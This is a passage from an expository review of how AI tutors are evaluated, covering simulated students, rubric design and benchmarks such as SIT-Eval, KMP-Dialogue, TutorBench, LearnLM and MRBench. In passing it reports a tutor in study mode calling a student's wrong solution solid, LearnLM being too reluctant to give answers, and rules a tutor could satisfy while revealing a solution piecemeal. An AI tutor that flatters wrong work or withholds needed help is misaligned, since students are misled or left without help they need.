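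The full text of SIT-Eval shows that the 1,292 conversation turns in its abstract come from a check of the judge, not from the benchmark of eight models, as the abstract says. For this check, Mussabayev and colleagues generated 500 synthetic sessions in which they already knew which replies followed the rules. Three experts inspected 100 of these sessions, which contained 1,292 "turn-level items". The number probably counts student and tutor messages separately, since half of it, 646, is close to the 650 turns of GPT-5's run on 100 problems. The benchmark itself must be several times larger, because it ran 14 combinations of model and prompt on 100 problems each.

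### Rare situations or realistic ones

The case for equal sampling is that rare situations matter and ordinary transcripts contain few of them. If a student panics once in 500 turns, this will happen every day on a tutor with millions of users. To see 50 cases, an evaluator would need about 25,000 turns of natural conversation, but about 450 with SIT-Eval.

However, the overall score is then a poor measure of how the tutor does in ordinary use. With the short prompt, GPT-5 scores slightly higher than Claude overall, but Claude scores 92% to GPT-5's 84% when the student has just got a step right. If half of all student turns were correct steps and the other eight actions shared the rest equally, Claude would lead overall by about 80% to 78%. An evaluator should therefore report the result for each situation separately, and take the weights for any overall score from logs of real students.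 SIT-Eval allows this because its probabilities are adjustable.

Equal sampling also makes some common situations rare. A real student who is stuck often stays stuck for several turns, and that is when a tutor is most likely to take over. But if the program draws each action independently, the chance that any given four turns in a row are all "stuck" is (1/9)⁴, or 1 in 6,561. The rules might also fail to catch a tutor that takes over. When the student was stuck in the sample session, the judge applied the rules on asking one question and releasing information in portions, but not the rule against revealing new information, so a tutor could give away the whole solution in portions and still pass at every turn.

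The most serious departure from realism is that the student's progress doesn't depend on the teaching. The plan fixes the kind of action the student takes next, so Reply A and Reply C to the fraction mistake would be followed by the same kind of action. The student may make another wrong attempt after an excellent hint, or give a full solution after an empty reply. This makes the comparison between tutors fair, but SIT-Eval therefore tests how a tutor reacts and not whether its reactions help the student. Mussabayev and colleagues acknowledge that they measure rule-following instead of learning, and that they have not checked how realistic their abrupt conversations are.

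### How simulated students compare with real ones

Most other tests with simulated students let the student respond freely to the tutor, so their results depend on how lifelike the student is. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how lifelike simulated students are. They used online chats between trained tutors and middle school students about multiple-choice math problems on Eedi, a learning platform. At each student turn in 382 of these chats, they gave a model the real conversation so far, had it write a possible next message from the student, and compared that with what the student had written.

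| Simulated student | Same kind of turn | Right or wrong, as the real student was | Same error, when the real student was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 with a simple prompt | 50% | 59% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1 with a summary of the real student's behavior | 51% | 68% | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on real chats | 68% | 58% | 5% |

Many researchers simulate students as in the first row, by giving a general model a few instructions. The 59% in that row's middle column is less impressive than it looks, because most real answers in the chats were correct and the prompted models mostly gave correct answers, so they often matched by default. The prompted models also asked for information too often, and too rarely went off topic or just acknowledged what the tutor had said.

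Prompted simulated students also wrote too much. Real students averaged about 4 words per turn, while GPT-4.1 averaged about 11, even when it had a similar real conversation to imitate. The trained Llama model wrote slightly too little, at about 2 words per turn. It was closer to real students on most measures, but its replies varied little from one student to the next, unlike those of real students.

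A simulated student fails to match the real student's error if it gives a right answer or makes a different mistake, and even two real children at the same point in a lesson could make different mistakes. The 2% score for matching errors therefore doesn't mean that 98% of the simulated errors were unrealistic. Scarlatos and colleagues don't know how high a perfect simulation would score. But the score in the second row is hard to excuse, because that model had a summary of what the student did in the conversation and still reproduced the error less than a fifth of the time.

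Their test also uses fixed histories, but to evaluate the simulated student. The model writes each turn as a continuation of the real conversation, not of its own earlier turns, so the scores don't include problems that would arise over a whole session. Cao et al. (2026), who study simulated students for training teachers, warn that these students can drift from turn to turn and sound like experts or AI assistants instead of learners.

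Teachers who have worked with simulated students notice some of the same faults. In *Can LLMs Effectively Simulate Human Learners?*, Martynova, Macina and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 teachers who had helped to create MathDial, where GPT-3.5 played the student. The teachers had held an average of 35 conversations each. Ten found the students rather attentive, and eight saw little emotion. They said that real students get frustrated, frightened or embarrassed when they are confused, and some go quiet or give up, but the simulated students always tried again. Teachers also said that the simulated students' language was too complex and that their knowledge sometimes grew in huge jumps instead of gradually.

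The simulated students wrote 68% of the words in MathDial, while human students in other collections wrote 12% to 34%. This is a rough comparison, because the other collections come from whole-class math lessons and language tutoring. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and 12 teachers are a small group.

Yet when teachers rated their MathDial conversations one at a time, they called 79% of them typical of a sixth grader. The student overcame the confusion in 83% of the conversations rated typical and 43% of the others. Teachers may have found a student more believable when the teaching worked. If so, an overall rating of realism is a weak check on a simulated student, because a student who learns too easily would pass it.

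### How a simulated student can flatter a tutor

Adak and colleagues list five recurring hazards, and all of them tend to make the tutor look better than it is.

One problem with simulated students is fake confusion, where the student claims not to understand but has no underlying misunderstanding. A model told to "act confused about fractions" may give the wrong answer 2/5, say "I don't get it" and then accept the first hint without trouble. An evaluator can detect this by checking whether the mistake lasts as long as it does in real conversations, and whether the student recovers from it in the same way.

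Leaked competence is the opposite problem, in which the model uses knowledge the student shouldn't have. Because the model can already add fractions, it may find the common denominator unaided after Reply B ("Nice try, check your work"), and the evaluation would wrongly credit the tutor. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *Can LLMs Reliably Simulate Real Students’ Abilities in Mathematics and Reading Comprehension?*, found that strong general models outperformed the average student at every grade when they weren't told to act like students. Telling a model to act like a student in a certain grade changed its results, but no combination of model and prompt matched real students across both subjects and all grades. The evaluator should at least keep the solution out of the simulated student's prompt and check that the simulated student's accuracy fits its intended level.

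A profile leaks when its description of the student determines whether the student succeeds. Suppose a profile describes a student who likes pictures, and the simulated student solves 1/2 + 1/3 as soon as the tutor mentions a drawing, whatever the drawing shows. A tutor that mentions drawings will then seem very good at adapting to the student. Changing the profile while keeping the student's knowledge the same shows whether the stated preference affects what the student can solve.

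An evaluation becomes circular when the same family of models plays the student and judges the tutor, since both may favor the same kinds of replies. In SIT-Eval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote both sides of the synthetic sessions that Mussabayev and colleagues used to check the judge. It was also the judge and the top-ranked tutor. When Gemini 2.5 Flash regraded the top two tutors' sessions, Claude still led Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 84% to 79%. This makes a biased judge less likely, but the new judge graded the same conversations, so it could not reveal any advantage Claude got from the simulated student.

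Finally, simulated students may learn unrealistically. A simulated student may improve after almost any hint, as Zhang and colleagues found in their replays, or suddenly understand everything after several turns of no progress. In either case, the evaluator can't tell whether the tutor's teaching caused the improvement.

### What a simulator has to get right

A student can sound like a child and still be useless for a test. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) argues that validity depends on stating explicitly what the simulated learner knows and how that knowledge changes, not on fluent and expressive dialogue. Adak and colleagues separate three properties that researchers should check against real students:

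- **Behavior:** it makes the kinds of mistakes that students make, and asks for help about as often.
- **Level:** its success rate fits the ability it is meant to have, and falls as problems get harder.
- **Response to teaching:** it changes in a realistic way after different tutor moves.

The third is the hardest to check and matters most for comparing tutors. An evaluator could start many sessions from the same wrong answer, 2/5, and split them between Reply A, Reply B and Reply C. If the simulated student reaches 5/6 equally often after all three, the evaluator can't use it to tell a good tutor from a bad one. If it does best after Reply A, the evaluator should also give it 1/4 + 1/5 without help, to see whether it learned anything or just copied. A program that teaches nothing, like the one in MathDial that only repeated "What is the next step?", is a useful baseline for a real tutor's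 score.

How much validation a simulator needs depends on the claim. If an evaluator only wants to test whether a tutor stays on task when a student asks about the weather, the simulated student just has to ask about the weather convincingly. But an evaluator who claims that one tutor gets students to the answer in fewer turns than another needs evidence that the simulated student learns at a realistic rate. Such evidence is often missing. Martynova and colleagues cite a review which found that almost half of the studies with simulated learners had not checked whether the simulation was realistic enough. Most existing checks come from math, and a simulator that passes them may still poorly represent a student writing an essay.

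### Tests over several sessions

A human tutor who remembers that a student added the denominators when adding fractions in September has an advantage if the student does it again in November. LongTutor, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether a tutor model can use this kind of history. Each of its 1,000 human-annotated cases includes 199 records about one learner. The tutor has to find the relevant evidence, diagnose the learner's difficulty and then teach.

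Separating these three tasks shows where a tutor goes wrong. It may never find the September mistake, or find it and treat it as a careless slip, or diagnose it correctly and then give the same explanation it would give anyone. Any of these failures could lead to the same unhelpful reply. *RegulaTutor* (2026), which describes a system for long-term tutoring, uses LongTutor to compare newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 with and without the system's support.

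LongTutor is still a fixed-history test, though with a very long history. The tutor had no part in creating the 199 records, so the test can't show whether the tutor's own teaching in September would have prevented the mistake in November. EduClaw-Bench, another 2026 benchmark, comes closer to showing this by having a tutor meet the same simulated learner repeatedly. But Adak and colleagues warn that small errors in a simulated student compound over many sessions and can distort the ranking of tutors. A simulated student who learns slightly too fast in one session may be far ahead of any real child after twenty. The researchers argue that the field mainly lacks studies that follow the same real learners over time and connect the tutor's actions to the learners' later performance.

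## Turning teaching principles into a rubric

Most rubrics for grading a tutor's replies start from a principle such as "ask good questions," but two graders who accept the principle can still mark the same reply differently. In the session that walked a student through 1/2 + 1/3, the tutor asked what 1 × 3 is. One grader might call that a good question because it is clear and the student can answer it, while another might call it a bad one because answering it takes no understanding of fractions.

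### From a principle to a criterion

To get the two graders to agree, a criterion has to name the situation it applies to, the behavior a grader can point to in the text, and what counts as failure. "Ask good questions" might become:

- **Situation:** The student has just made a first wrong attempt, and the tutor has not given a hint yet.
- **Behavior:** The reply asks about the student's own answer or working, and a correct response to the question would conflict with the mistake.
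- **Failure:** The reply has no question, or its question would fit any problem ("Are you sure?"), or the student could answer it without running into the mistake ("What is 1 × 3?").

Reply C passes because a student who sees that 2/5 is less than 1/2 has a reason to doubt the sum. The criterion is narrower than the principle, and it fails some questions that many teachers like, such as "How did you get the 5?" An evaluator who values those questions has to widen the behavior line to include them. That is a decision about teaching, which other people can dispute only after it is written down.

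Many criteria apply only in some situations, so a rubric needs to name those situations. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch et al., 2024) compared two Google tutors, and most of its questions had a sample of over 100. The question about guiding students to discover their own mistakes had 44, and the one about adapting to the student's emotions had 38. A grader who has to mark every conversation on such questions must either make up a grade or mark the tutor down because the student made no mistake. SIT-Eval avoids this with if-then rules.

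Each rubric item should score something the tutor wrote. *Geist in the Machine* (2026) describes a rubric that needed four versions, partly because the first mixed up what the tutor noticed about the learner, what the tutor did, and what the learner did in response. An item like "Understands the student" invites the same confusion, because a grader can't see understanding and has to guess at it from the reply. The first version also had 14 dimensions but measured fewer than 14 separate qualities, reflected a language model's description of good tutoring instead of research on learning, and left out factual accuracy.

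*LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026), which is about training language models in general, includes a prompt with four rules for writing criteria. A grader should be able to apply each criterion without reading the others, each should test exactly one thing, no two should overlap, and together they should cover a range of qualities. The rule about testing one thing is easy to break. For example, a grader can't tell how to score "The reply is encouraging and corrects the mistake" when only half of it is true. Google's LearnLM team found several such items in its rubric and split them up for *LearnLM* (2024).

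An easy way to test a criterion's wording is to have two people mark the same twenty replies separately. If they disagree, the evaluator should check whether the criterion is unclear before questioning the graders' judgment.

### General criteria, principles and single items

An evaluator must also decide how widely to apply each criterion. The LearnLM team uses the same criteria for every conversation. In KMP-Dialogue, Shi and colleagues add criteria that depend on the teaching principle the reply should follow. *TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025) uses new criteria that experts wrote for each test item.

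| Design | Example | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| General criteria | The tutor does not give away answers too quickly | The same rubric works for any conversation | The grader decides what "too quickly" means |
| Criteria for a principle | The practice problem is hard enough to be useful, but within the student's reach | The scores show which kind of teaching a model is weak at | Someone has to choose the principle first |
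| Criteria for one item | The reply reveals the final answer, 2.74 | There is little left to interpret | They are expensive to write, and may favor replies like the one their author had in mind |

Some benchmarks mix these designs. *CSTutorBench* (2026), a test of small models as programming tutors, applies some criteria to every reply and four others only where they fit. This keeps irrelevant criteria from diluting the score, but it can leave few questions to test a criterion. The benchmark has 17 questions, and one of the four special criteria applies to only one of them. Another, whether the tutor acknowledges the student's earlier attempts, applies to six. The 11 models scored between 8% and 67% on this criterion. A gap that wide suggests a real difference between the best and worst models, but six questions are too few to rank models with similar scores.

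Separate criteria for each test item make most sense when good teaching depends on details that a general rubric would miss. *TutorCaseBench* (2026) tests how tutors respond to students with learning and behavioral difficulties, using criteria from published case studies of such students. When models had to write their own replies, the best of the 11 tested satisfied a criterion in only 55.8% of cases. The models were better at picking a suitable strategy from a list, so a multiple-choice test would have overstated their tutoring ability.

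*MMTutorBench* (2025) offers a good compromise for an evaluator with limited time. It uses the same six dimensions for every math problem, but fills in the details from what an instructor said next in a video. One dimension is whether the reply identifies the key observation at the current step. For 1/2 + 1/3, the evaluator would only have to write down that halves and thirds are pieces of different sizes.

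### Choosing the labels

Yes/no labels are the simplest because the grader has to find only one boundary, but they lose information. Under the criterion "the reply does not reveal a key step," a tutor that mentions sixths gets the same label as one that writes out the whole solution.

A three-level label can separate these two tutors, but both boundaries between levels need a description. Without descriptions, graders tend to use "partly" for anything they are unsure about. In *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (2025), experts used a three-level rubric with descriptions to rate Google's Learn Your Way, a system that adapts textbook material to the student. For clear learning goals, the top level was for goals that were clearly stated and user-friendly, the middle level for goals that were stated but not elaborated, and the bottom level for goals that were missing, unclear or inconsistent.

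With win/tie/lose labels, the grader compares two replies without having to decide how good either one is. This can pick up small differences, but a reply's label depends on which reply it is compared with. Reply B ("Nice try, check your work") beats Reply A on leaving work for the student but loses to Reply C on giving the student something to do. A reply can also win when both are useless. *Beyond Benchmarking* (2025) had a judge compare pairs of personalized feedback on quizzes, and states that its +1, 0 and −1 labels describe relative differences, not absolute quality.

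A yes/no score suits things a tutor must never do, a three-level score suits skills where partial success is common and worth knowing about, and a win/tie/lose score suits choosing between two versions of a tutor.

### KMP-Dialogue: criteria tied to a principle

Shi and colleagues built the conversations in KMP-Dialogue mostly with language models:

1. For each of about 6,000 math problems, a model writes harder follow-up questions, student solutions with corrections, similar practice problems, and questions from a confused student with answers.
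2. A model arranges some of this material into a plan for a session. It invents a student and a tutor, and assigns one or two teaching principles to each tutor turn.
3. Five PhD students in computer science check the plans. They threw out 451 of 5,910, for instance because a follow-up question came before the student had solved the main problem, and trimmed endings in which student and tutor only exchanged thanks and goodbyes.
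4. A model turns each plan into a full conversation. The benchmark has about 4,600 of these, with an average of 9.3 exchanges.
5. The researchers cut a conversation just before a tutor turn and keep that turn as the reference reply.

The six principles, from a 2015 book for teachers by Allison and Tharby, are challenge, explanation, modelling (demonstrating a method), practice, questioning and feedback. The rubric has 22 criteria, three for each principle and four that apply to every reply. Seven criteria apply to a reply with one assigned principle, and ten apply to a reply with two.

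For each criterion, the judge decides whether the tested reply wins, ties or loses against the reference reply. The judge is told that ties should be rare. Many criteria cover more than one aspect of a reply. For example, the general criterion on coherence and relevance lists six, including whether the reply addresses the student's last turn and whether it suits the student's profile, but the judge gives one label for all six. If a reply is better on three aspects and worse on the other three, the judge has to decide which matter more.

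The score on each criterion is a win rate, and the composite averages these rates in two steps. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the six principle scores are 80.0 for challenge, 79.3 for explanation, 71.2 for modelling, 69.1 for practice, 79.3 for questioning and 72.2 for feedback:

(80.0 + 79.3 + 71.2 + 69.1 + 79.3 + 72.2) / 6 = 75.2

Its score on the general criteria is 69.8, so the composite is

(75.2 + 69.8) / 2 = 72.5

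The general criteria therefore make up half of the composite score, and each principle makes up a twelfth, regardless of how many replies tested it. The judge also gives an overall verdict on each reply, and Claude won 87.1% of these. Anyone who quotes a KMP-Dialogue score should say whether it is the composite or the overall verdict.

The composite score can hide large differences between models. LearnLM-2.0-Flash scores 58.6 and Qwen2.5-72B scores 58.3, but LearnLM gets only 24.9 on modelling, compared with Qwen's 71.5. On challenge, LearnLM leads by 77.3 to 50.5. The better choice therefore depends on whether a teacher wants the tutor to demonstrate methods or set hard problems.

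The full breakdown of DeepSeek-V3's 676 losses on the overall verdict looks like this:

| Type of failure | Share of losses |
|---|---|
| Flawed scaffolding (too much or too little help) | 32.5% |
| Substituting another action for the one requested | 25.8% |
| Asking a vague question instead of doing what the instructions requested | 23.4% |
| Choosing an unsuitable problem, example or method | 11.0% |
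| Factual error | 4.8% |
| Generic or poorly pitched interaction | 2.4% |

Substitution and vague questions together make up 49.2% of DeepSeek-V3's losses, so in about half of them it had not followed its instructions. In one case, a student had solved a problem about election results by reasoning with percentages. The tutor was supposed to demonstrate a formal algebraic method next, but DeepSeek-V3 summarized the student's solution and offered another problem.

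KMP-Dialogue doesn't test whether a tutor can choose the right principle, since the instructions name it. This is a serious gap because much of Wood's account of good tutoring is about deciding what a learner needs next, and here a model has already made that decision.

A tutor can even be marked down for a good teaching choice. In another case, a student had just understood that a word problem meant *x*/6 + 7 = 19, and the instructions told the tutor to demonstrate the solution. DeepSeek-V3 said the first step was to subtract 7 from both sides and asked whether the student would like to try it. The reference reply solved the equation and left the student only the calculation 6 × 72 + 7. Shi and colleagues count DeepSeek-V3's reply as evasion, which is fair given the instructions. But many teachers would have let the student try, because the student had just said "I think I get it now."

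The reference replies need checking too. One problem asks for the largest digit A for which the three-digit number A74, divided by 5, gives a two-digit quotient and a remainder of 4. The answer is 4, since 474 = 5 × 94 + 4. DeepSeek-V3's confused reply concluded that no such digit exists, so it deserved to lose. But the reference reply states that A74 equals 499, which is impossible because A74 ends in 74, and then uses the first digit of 499 as the answer. The paper calls this solution mathematically correct. The judge's prompt also describes the reference reply as "expert-crafted or high-quality," which could make the judge less likely to notice such an error.

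### TutorBench: criteria for each test item

TutorBench, from Scale AI, covers six high school subjects: biology, physics, chemistry, statistics, calculus and computer science. Of its 1,490 samples, 828 include an image of a student's work. Each sample is one of three tasks: adapting an explanation to a student's follow-up question, assessing a student's solution and giving feedback, or writing a hint for a student partway through a problem.

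For each sample, an expert in the subject wrote an ideal reply and then a list of 3 to 39 pass/fail criteria based on it, for a total of 15,220. A critical criterion has a weight of 5 and a minor one a weight of 1. Serious faults, such as revealing the answer when the student should only get a hint, have a weight of −5. The score for a reply is

score = (sum of the weights of all criteria that apply to the reply) / (sum of all positive weights)

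In one sample, a student asks for a hint on a statistics problem. Its criteria, with weights in parentheses, include explaining that the square root of the variance gives the standard deviation (5), using clear formatting (1) and revealing the final answer of 2.74 (−5). If these were the only criteria, a well-formatted reply with the explanation would score 6/6, or 1. If it also revealed the answer, it would score (5 + 1 − 5)/6, or about 0.17. Srinivasa and colleagues say that scores run from 0 to 1, but by their formula, a reply that only revealed the answer would score below zero.

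Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score at publication, 55.65%, just ahead of GPT-5 with 55.33%. The researchers had selected for difficulty by running five models on every candidate sample and keeping only the samples on which at least three models scored below 50%. The scores therefore don't mean that the best models fail at almost half of tutoring.

Models passed about 54% of the criteria on recognizing what a student had done right, but only 33% of those on including examples or analogies. Among the tasks, they did worst at adapting an explanation to a student's confusion, averaging 47%.

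On Scale Labs' *TutorBench* leaderboard in late November 2026, Muse Spark was far ahead with 68.55%, and GPT-5.4 Pro came second with 56.62%. Gemini 2.5 Pro was still third, while its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored only 52.99%. No model name on the list includes a date later than March 2026, so the ranking is of little use for judging the newest models.

Newer models don't always score higher, possibly because they haven't become better tutors or because they teach in ways that the criteria don't reward. For example, GPT-5 scored 46.94% in study mode, OpenAI's tutoring setting for ChatGPT, about eight points lower than without it. Study mode often gave part of an explanation and ended with a question to the student, and Srinivasa and colleagues acknowledge that TutorBench is unsuitable for such partial replies. But this doesn't fully explain the lower score, because study mode's complete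 replies also scored lower. In one case, it called a student's wrong solution solid.

Reply C would probably score badly here as well. Suppose an expert's ideal reply to 2/5 says that the answer is too small, explains that the pieces differ in size and suggests a drawing. Reply C would miss most of the criteria drawn from that reply, even if the tutor was going to make the same points over the next three turns. An evaluator can reduce this bias by collecting several good replies that take different approaches and requiring only what they have in common.

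### LearnLM: general criteria and expert graders

In *LearnLM*, a Google team evaluates tutors using general criteria and experienced graders. The team wrote 49 scenarios in subjects ranging from the arts to computer science. Each scenario specifies a student's goal and personality, and instructions for the tutor. An educator plays the student in two sessions of at least ten turns, each with a different tutor model. Other experts then read both sessions without knowing which model is which. They rate each session on 29 statements, using a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree," and answer five questions comparing the two tutors.

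Of the 29 statements, 25 fall under five principles: managing cognitive load, inspiring active learning, deepening metacognition (students' awareness of their own thinking), stimulating curiosity and adapting to the learner. The other four are about accuracy, admitting uncertainty, refusing reasonable questions and overall quality. Graders can also choose "not applicable," but they must then give a reason: the behavior would have made no sense in the conversation, the tutor had no opportunity for it, or something else.

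Words such as "appropriate" and "effectively" appear throughout the rubric and require a lot of judgment from graders. This wording would be riskier with untrained graders, but the team's graders had advanced degrees and at least two years of tutoring experience, and about three of them reviewed each pair of sessions.

The rubric also includes two statements that guard against opposite mistakes, that the tutor "does not give away answers too quickly" and that it "does not withhold information unproductively." Reply A does badly on the first and Reply B on the second. If the rubric had only the first statement, a tutor that never explains anything would score well. This is a real danger, since one participant complained that LearnLM was too reluctant to give answers when the student clearly needed them.

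The experts preferred LearnLM to all three other models, with an average preference strength of +31% over GPT-4o, +13% over Gemini 1.5 Pro and +11% over Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These percentages measure how strongly the experts preferred LearnLM on the rating scale, not how often they preferred it.

*Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025) later compared AI tutors using 1,333 pairs of sessions. Experts preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro to its rivals in 73.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties. On helping students reach their learning goal, the experts who read the sessions rated Gemini clearly first, but the educators who had played the students rated it level with ChatGPT-4o. One educator said of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it," but thought it was a poor tutor. Even a carefully written criterion can give different results depending on whether the grader took part in the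 conversation or read it afterwards.

Google ran both comparisons on its own models, although the graders did not know which model was which. The 2025 rubric kept only the 25 statements under the five principles, so it no longer had a statement about inaccuracies, and high marks on it are not evidence that what a tutor taught was true.

After talking to schools and education companies, the LearnLM team concluded that ideal tutoring varies too much by subject, age and culture for a single definition. The team leaves the definition to the teacher or developer who writes the tutor's instructions, so one of the five comparison questions is about which tutor followed its instructions better. As in KMP-Dialogue, someone other than the tutor has made part of the teaching decision. This works when a teacher writes the instructions, but a student using a general chatbot at home has nobody to write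 them.

The method also seems to work beyond school subjects. In a small trial with 50 medical scenarios, nine physician educators preferred LearnLM to Gemini 1.5 Pro on all five questions. The 18 medical students who talked to the models had no decisive preference.

### A rubric for the fraction mistake

The rubric below is for a tutor's first reply to a student who wrote 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 and hasn't had a hint yet. An evaluator can use the same criteria for any other wrong sum of fractions by changing the details.

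| Criterion | The reply passes if | The reply fails if | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Correct math | Everything it says about the math is true | It contains a false statement or accepts 2/5 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2. About this mistake | It refers to 2/5 or to how the student got it | It would fit any wrong answer | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 3. Work left to the student | It states neither 5/6 nor the common denominator | It states either one | Fail | Pass | Pass |
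| 4. Clear next step | It asks for one specific thing the student can do now | It asks for nothing, or only for another look | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| 5. Route to a method | It points toward a way of getting the right sum | It gives no clue about how to add the fractions | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Reply A fails the second criterion because a tutor could send the same worked solution without reading the student's attempt. Reply B passes the first criterion only because it makes no mathematical claims. Reply C fails the last criterion because a student who realizes that 2/5 is too small still doesn't know how to add halves and thirds.

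A and B both pass two criteria and fail three, yet A does nearly all the work for the student and B gives almost no help. A developer who saw only the totals wouldn't know whether to make the tutor give more help or less.

The tutor could pass all five criteria by writing, "You added the 2 and the 3 on the bottom. Draw 1/2 and 1/3 on two bars of the same length. Are the pieces the same size?" Writing such a reply for every new rubric is worthwhile, because if nobody can write one, two of the criteria probably contradict each other.

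The rubric also depends on the situation described at its start. If the student has already drawn the bars, compared the pieces and written 2/5 again, they may need a worked example, but a tutor that still doesn't mention sixths would pass the third criterion.

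## Grading how a tutor handles a student's mistake

Dealing well with a mistake such as 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 takes a tutor five steps:

1. Notice that there is a mistake.
2. Find where it is. The student added the bottom numbers.
3. Work out why the student did that. One student may have borrowed the rule for multiplying fractions. Another may have taken one piece out of two and one piece out of three, and counted two pieces out of five.
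4. Guide the student, for example by drawing attention to the sizes of the pieces.
5. Make the next action clear, as in "Draw 1/2 and 1/3 on bars of the same length."

A tutor that manages one step can fail at the next. It may identify the 5 as wrong but attribute the error to carelessness and ask the student to add the numbers again. Or it may identify the student's reasoning correctly but then explain common denominators for three paragraphs, which leaves the student nothing to do.

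### Passing one step and failing the next

Language models have found it harder to locate an error in a solution than to solve the problem. Llama-3.1-405B solves about 97% of GSM8K problems. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025) gave it 1,002 wrong solutions to problems from that dataset, and it found the first wrong step in 50% of them, or 62% when it was also given a worked solution. The best of the six models, LearnLM-1.5-Pro, scored 55% without the worked solution and 64% with it. Picking a step at random would succeed 18% of the time. Whether a model could solve a problem had little bearing on whether it could find the student's error.

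A worked solution only partly helps a model find a student's error, as one of the problems shows. A space station has three identical cylinders and 72 rooms, and the student has to find the total number of kitchens. The student sets up an equation, correctly works out that each cylinder has 5 kitchens, and then gives 5 as the total. The worked solution reaches 15 in fewer steps and without an equation, so a model can't find the error by comparing the two line by line. Most models did better when they first rewrote the worked solution to follow the student's method. For Llama-3-70B, this raised accuracy from 50% to 61%.

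When a student had misread the question, the models tended to place the error too late in the solution. A tutor that does this will send the student to recheck correct arithmetic.

A tutor can recognize that an answer is wrong without knowing why the student got it wrong. *MisconceptDialogue* (Lee, Woo and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on both skills. Mistral-7B was the best at telling right answers from wrong ones in a mixed set, but the worst at choosing which of 55 known misconceptions lay behind an error, getting at most 26% right with any prompt. Qwen3.5-9B was third at telling right answers from wrong ones and first at identifying misconceptions, with 55% right. Five models are too few to establish that the two skills are unrelated, but anyone who chose among these models by how well they noticed mistakes would have picked the one that was worst at diagnosing them.

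*Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue* (Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) treats diagnosis as a separate task. The system generates possible misconceptions from the conversation, and a second model ranks them. When Lee and colleagues tried this approach, Mistral-7B's score rose from 8% to 26%, but Qwen3.5-9B did slightly worse than with a plain prompt.

### The eight criteria of MRBench

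MRBench is the benchmark that Maurya and colleagues built around their eight criteria for replies to mistakes:

| Criterion | What the grader decides | Desired label |
|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | Does the reply recognize that the student made a mistake? | Yes |
| Mistake location | Does it point to a real mistake and show where it is? | Yes |
| Revealing the answer | Does it state the final answer, right or wrong? | No |
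| Providing guidance | Does it offer correct and relevant help, such as a hint or an explanation? | Yes |
| Actionability | Is it clear what the student should do next? | Yes |
| Coherence | Is it consistent with what the student has said? | Yes |
| Tutor tone | Is it encouraging, neutral or offensive? | Encouraging |
| Human-likeness | Does it sound natural? | Yes |

Six of the criteria use the labels "yes," "to some extent" and "no." For revealing the answer, the grader chooses between "yes, and the answer is correct," "yes, but the answer is incorrect" and "no." The first five criteria cover most of handling a mistake, but none covers why the student made it. A reply can earn every desired label by telling the student that the bottom number is wrong and suggesting a drawing, even if the tutor doesn't know what the student was thinking.

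For the three replies to the fraction mistake, a grader might choose these labels:

| Criterion | Reply A (full solution) | Reply B ("Nice try, check your work") | Reply C (is 2/5 more or less than 1/2?) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake identification | To some extent | To some extent | Yes |
| Mistake location | No | No | To some extent |
| Revealing the answer | Yes, and correct | No | No |
| Providing guidance | Yes | No | To some extent |
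| Actionability | No | To some extent | Yes |

Some of these grades are debatable. Reply C never says that 2/5 is wrong, so a strict grader might mark it down on the first criterion. The guidance in Reply C is correct but incomplete. Reply A gets full marks for guidance because an explanation counts as guidance even when it leaves the student nothing to work out.

Maurya and colleagues summarize the labels with the desired-annotation match rate, which is the share of replies that receive the desired label on a criterion:

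match rate = (replies with the desired label) / (all graded replies)

One of the three replies has the desired label for mistake identification, so the match rate is 33%. The match rate for mistake location is zero because "to some extent" counts the same as "no." The desired label for revealing the answer is "no," so a high match rate there means the tutor rarely gave the answer away.

### What MRBench found

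The benchmark has 192 conversations, each of which stops just after the student makes a mistake or shows confusion. Of these, 60 come from Bridge, a collection of real chats between tutors and elementary school students, and 132 come from MathDial, where a model played the student. Seven models wrote the next reply to every conversation. Adding one expert human reply for each conversation, and a novice tutor's reply for each of the 60 from Bridge, gives 1,596 replies in total. Four people with postgraduate degrees in computer science labeled them. These are the match rates in percent:

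| Tutor | Identifies the mistake | Locates it | Does not reveal the answer | Gives guidance | Clear next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-405B | 94 | 84 | 81 | 77 | 74 |
| GPT-4 | 94 | 84 | 53 | 76 | 46 |
| Mistral | 93 | 73 | 86 | 64 | 70 |
| Claude Sonnet | 85 | 70 | 95 | 59 | 61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80 | 55 | 74 | 45 | 43 |
| Expert humans | 76 | 63 | 91 | 67 | 76 |
| Gemini | 63 | 40 | 68 | 38 | 43 |
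| Novice humans | 43 | 17 | 80 | 12 | 2 |
| Phi-3 | 29 | 26 | 74 | 18 | 12 |

The models are all out of date, but the pattern across the columns is still useful. GPT-4 and Llama-3.1-405B were equally good at identifying and locating mistakes, yet GPT-4 gave away the answer in 47% of its replies and Llama in 19%. GPT-4 was also much less likely to leave the student with a clear next step. (The two models' scores for identifying and locating are identical to two decimal places, even within each source dataset, so a copying error is possible.)

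GPT-4 revealed the answer more often on easier problems, doing so in about three quarters of the Bridge conversations and about a third of those from MathDial. Many Bridge problems have only one step, such as a single multiplication, and it is hard to explain that step without doing it.

The novice tutors had the opposite problem. Of their 60 replies, 90% were encouraging, but only one made clear what the student should do next. Maurya and colleagues describe many of them as short and ambiguous, like "this is a good try," which is Reply B without the request to check.

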